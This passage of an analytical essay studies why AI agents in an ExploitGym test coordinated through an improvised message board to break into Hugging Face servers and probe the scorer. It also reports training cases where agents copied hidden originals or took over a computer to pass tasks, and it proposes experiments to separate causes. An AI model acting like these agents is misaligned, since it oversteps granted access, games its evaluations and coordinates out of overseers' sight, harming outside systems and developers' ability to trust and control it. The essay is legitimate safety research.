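These agents could expect no later benefit for themselves, because information from a failed experiment would help only agents that were still running. Their sacrifice would make little sense if each agent cared only about its own score. It makes more sense if the agents had some concern for other agents' success, or had learned to do what a group asked of them.

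None of this looks like an attempt to survive. Agents accepted experiments that could end their runs, and the agent that started the board passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget. This only partly fits Bostrom's view of survival in software agents, because the successor had the same task as its predecessor but many of the other agents that benefited had different ones.

### How general was the subgoal?

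The agents had many different programs to break into, but most ended up seeking knowledge of the scorer, better internet access and credentials that might prove useful. Their subgoals converged to that extent, but their final goals were also much more alike than instrumental convergence requires, because all of them were trying to get a pass from the same scorer. An agent whose goal was to make paperclips would have no use for information about how ExploitGym marks its tasks.

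Earlier incidents at OpenAI involved a wider range of tasks. In May 2026, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it couldn't open, so it tried to get onto the internet. A few days later, another agent needed a missing file for a task involving proteins and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Internet access and help from others were useful for both tasks, which were otherwise unrelated. According to METR, agents from other companies have also improvised message boards.

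These cases support a limited form of convergence. When an agent lacks something it needs, access to more systems and helpers is useful for many different tasks, and some present agents try to get that access without permission. The cases are weaker evidence that an agent with everything it needs will keep gathering resources. Use of the board was strongly associated with impossible tasks, which suggests that being unable to finish in the expected way was an important cause.

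The pressure to get a passing score also matters. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. OpenAI wanted to measure whether an agent could exploit a particular weakness. Learning how to deceive the scorer didn't serve that purpose, but it was useful to an agent trying to pass. If developers reward agents for passing, even that narrow goal may lead to break-ins.

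### Means-end reasoning, habit or role-play

Behaviour of this kind has three plausible explanations. The agent may reason about what would help it reach its goal, it may repeat habits that training rewarded, or it may act out a kind of story that it learned from human writing. More than one can apply at once, and a habit formed in training may be a habit of reasoning about means and ends.

#### Reasoning about what would help

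The Hugging Face agents often changed their behaviour when an action became more or less promising. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose to over 90 per cent. Another agent prepared a risky experiment but cancelled it minutes before submitting it. It estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might ruin its task in more than 20 per cent.

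Other agents joined with much less thought. METR found that they often had no clear account of how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but few held back for that reason. One acknowledged this and continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. An agent can reason badly towards a goal, so poor plans do not rule out this explanation, but they suggest that the agents weighed costs and returns less carefully than the maximiser in the investment model.

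#### Repeating what training rewarded

OpenAI has direct evidence that training rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and also received a reward.

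OpenAI reviewed earlier training and found that cheating had become more common during the runs that contributed to the research model. In one of those runs, agents also explored systems outside their task more often as training continued. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant in one run, but its more serious forms increased sharply. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official communication tool, and thinks they probably carried this habit over to settings without it.

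This history makes the message board less surprising. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the shared software service, which erased the agents' messages. Within two days, agents in the new test were using the replacement as a message board again. They might have come up with the idea independently because it was useful, but the research model had trained while agents were already using such boards. Its successful experience may have made it more likely to think of the idea.

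The evidence doesn't establish how much of the attack these rewards caused. OpenAI compared different points in training but did not train a second model without those rewards, and METR did not investigate the causes. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause.

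#### Acting out a familiar story

Language models learn from human writing, including stories about machines that conspire or refuse to be switched off. Some of the Hugging Face agents used the language of such stories. One reacted to the message board with "OH MY GOD!" and others wrote about sacrifice and the "collective". But this dramatic language doesn't show what caused their actions. The agents also did long, technically demanding work that followed from their task, which is hard to explain as imitation of stories alone.

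Role-play is a more convincing explanation for some InstrumentalEval answers, because the prompt creates a character and hints at what it might do. Alparslan and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the wording by labelling whether each prompt sounded harmful, served a social good or presented people as an obstacle. Together, the labels explained about 15 per cent of the variation in scores. This is evidence against those features alone determining the answers, but a model may also respond to many details that the labels don't capture.

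In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that giving models the instructions and software it uses in its public products could reduce their tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. One possible reason is that the new instructions suggested a more responsible character. Another is that they told the models to stay within bounds, which would affect an agent that reasons about how to do what its users want. They also changed the setting, which might have kept a habit tied to the training environment from appearing.

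Reinforced habit has the most direct support as an explanation for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI observed both the rewards and the rise in similar behaviour. But the agents adapted their actions to new obstacles, so training probably reinforced something more flexible than a fixed routine. There is less evidence that role-play was the main cause. The evidence from the ROME case is too uncertain to favour any of the three explanations.

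### Changing the deadline

The explanations make different predictions about how an agent's behavior depends on the time it has left. OpenAI's figures come close to testing this. Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to take part in the message board. This is consistent with means-end reasoning, because a longer run gives an agent more time to benefit from resources. But it also gives the agent more time to get stuck, explore and find the board by accident.

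A controlled experiment could separate these effects. Suppose an agent has to complete as many small coding jobs as possible in a closed test environment, and normally completes one per step. It can see an idle computer that belongs to another team. The prompt doesn't mention the computer, but the agent can spend five steps connecting it and then complete two jobs per step. As in the workshop, connecting it lets the agent finish more jobs only if more than ten steps remain.

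All agents should learn about the computer at the same moment, so that those with longer runs don't have more chances to find it. Experimenters could then vary the deadline, the usefulness of the computer, the wording of the prompt and the agent's training:

| Change | Means-end reasoning | Trained habit | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps left instead of eight | Takes the computer much more often | Little change | Little change |
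| The computer can't help with the jobs | Stops taking it | May still take it if the setting resembles training | May still take it if the story suggests it |
| Plain wording instead of a story about a rogue AI | Little change | Little change | Takes it less often |
| A version trained without rewards for similar behaviour | Still takes it when it is useful | Takes it less often | Little change |

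An agent may also leave the computer alone because it respects the other team's property. That would be good behaviour, but it would make the explanations harder to compare, so the experimenters could include a version in which the computer belongs to nobody. If deadlines affect the agent's choice only in that version, the agent can work out when the resource is useful but doesn't take it from others.

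Experimenters could test how much the agent will give up to gain resources by varying what else it could do in the first five steps. If its normal work is blocked, as it was for many agents in ExploitGym, it loses nothing by connecting the computer. If it could complete five jobs in that time, connecting the computer means giving up an early payoff for a larger one later. An agent that gathers resources only when it is stuck would connect the computer only in the first version.

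Training might still produce a crude habit of gathering resources whenever a task is long. Experimenters could test for this by keeping the deadline at 20 steps and changing how long it takes to connect the computer. Without the computer, the agent can complete 20 jobs. If connecting it takes five steps, the agent can complete 30, but if connecting takes 12 steps, it can complete only 16. An agent that considers how many jobs it can complete should connect the computer only in the first case, while one that responds only to the length of the task would do the same thing in both.
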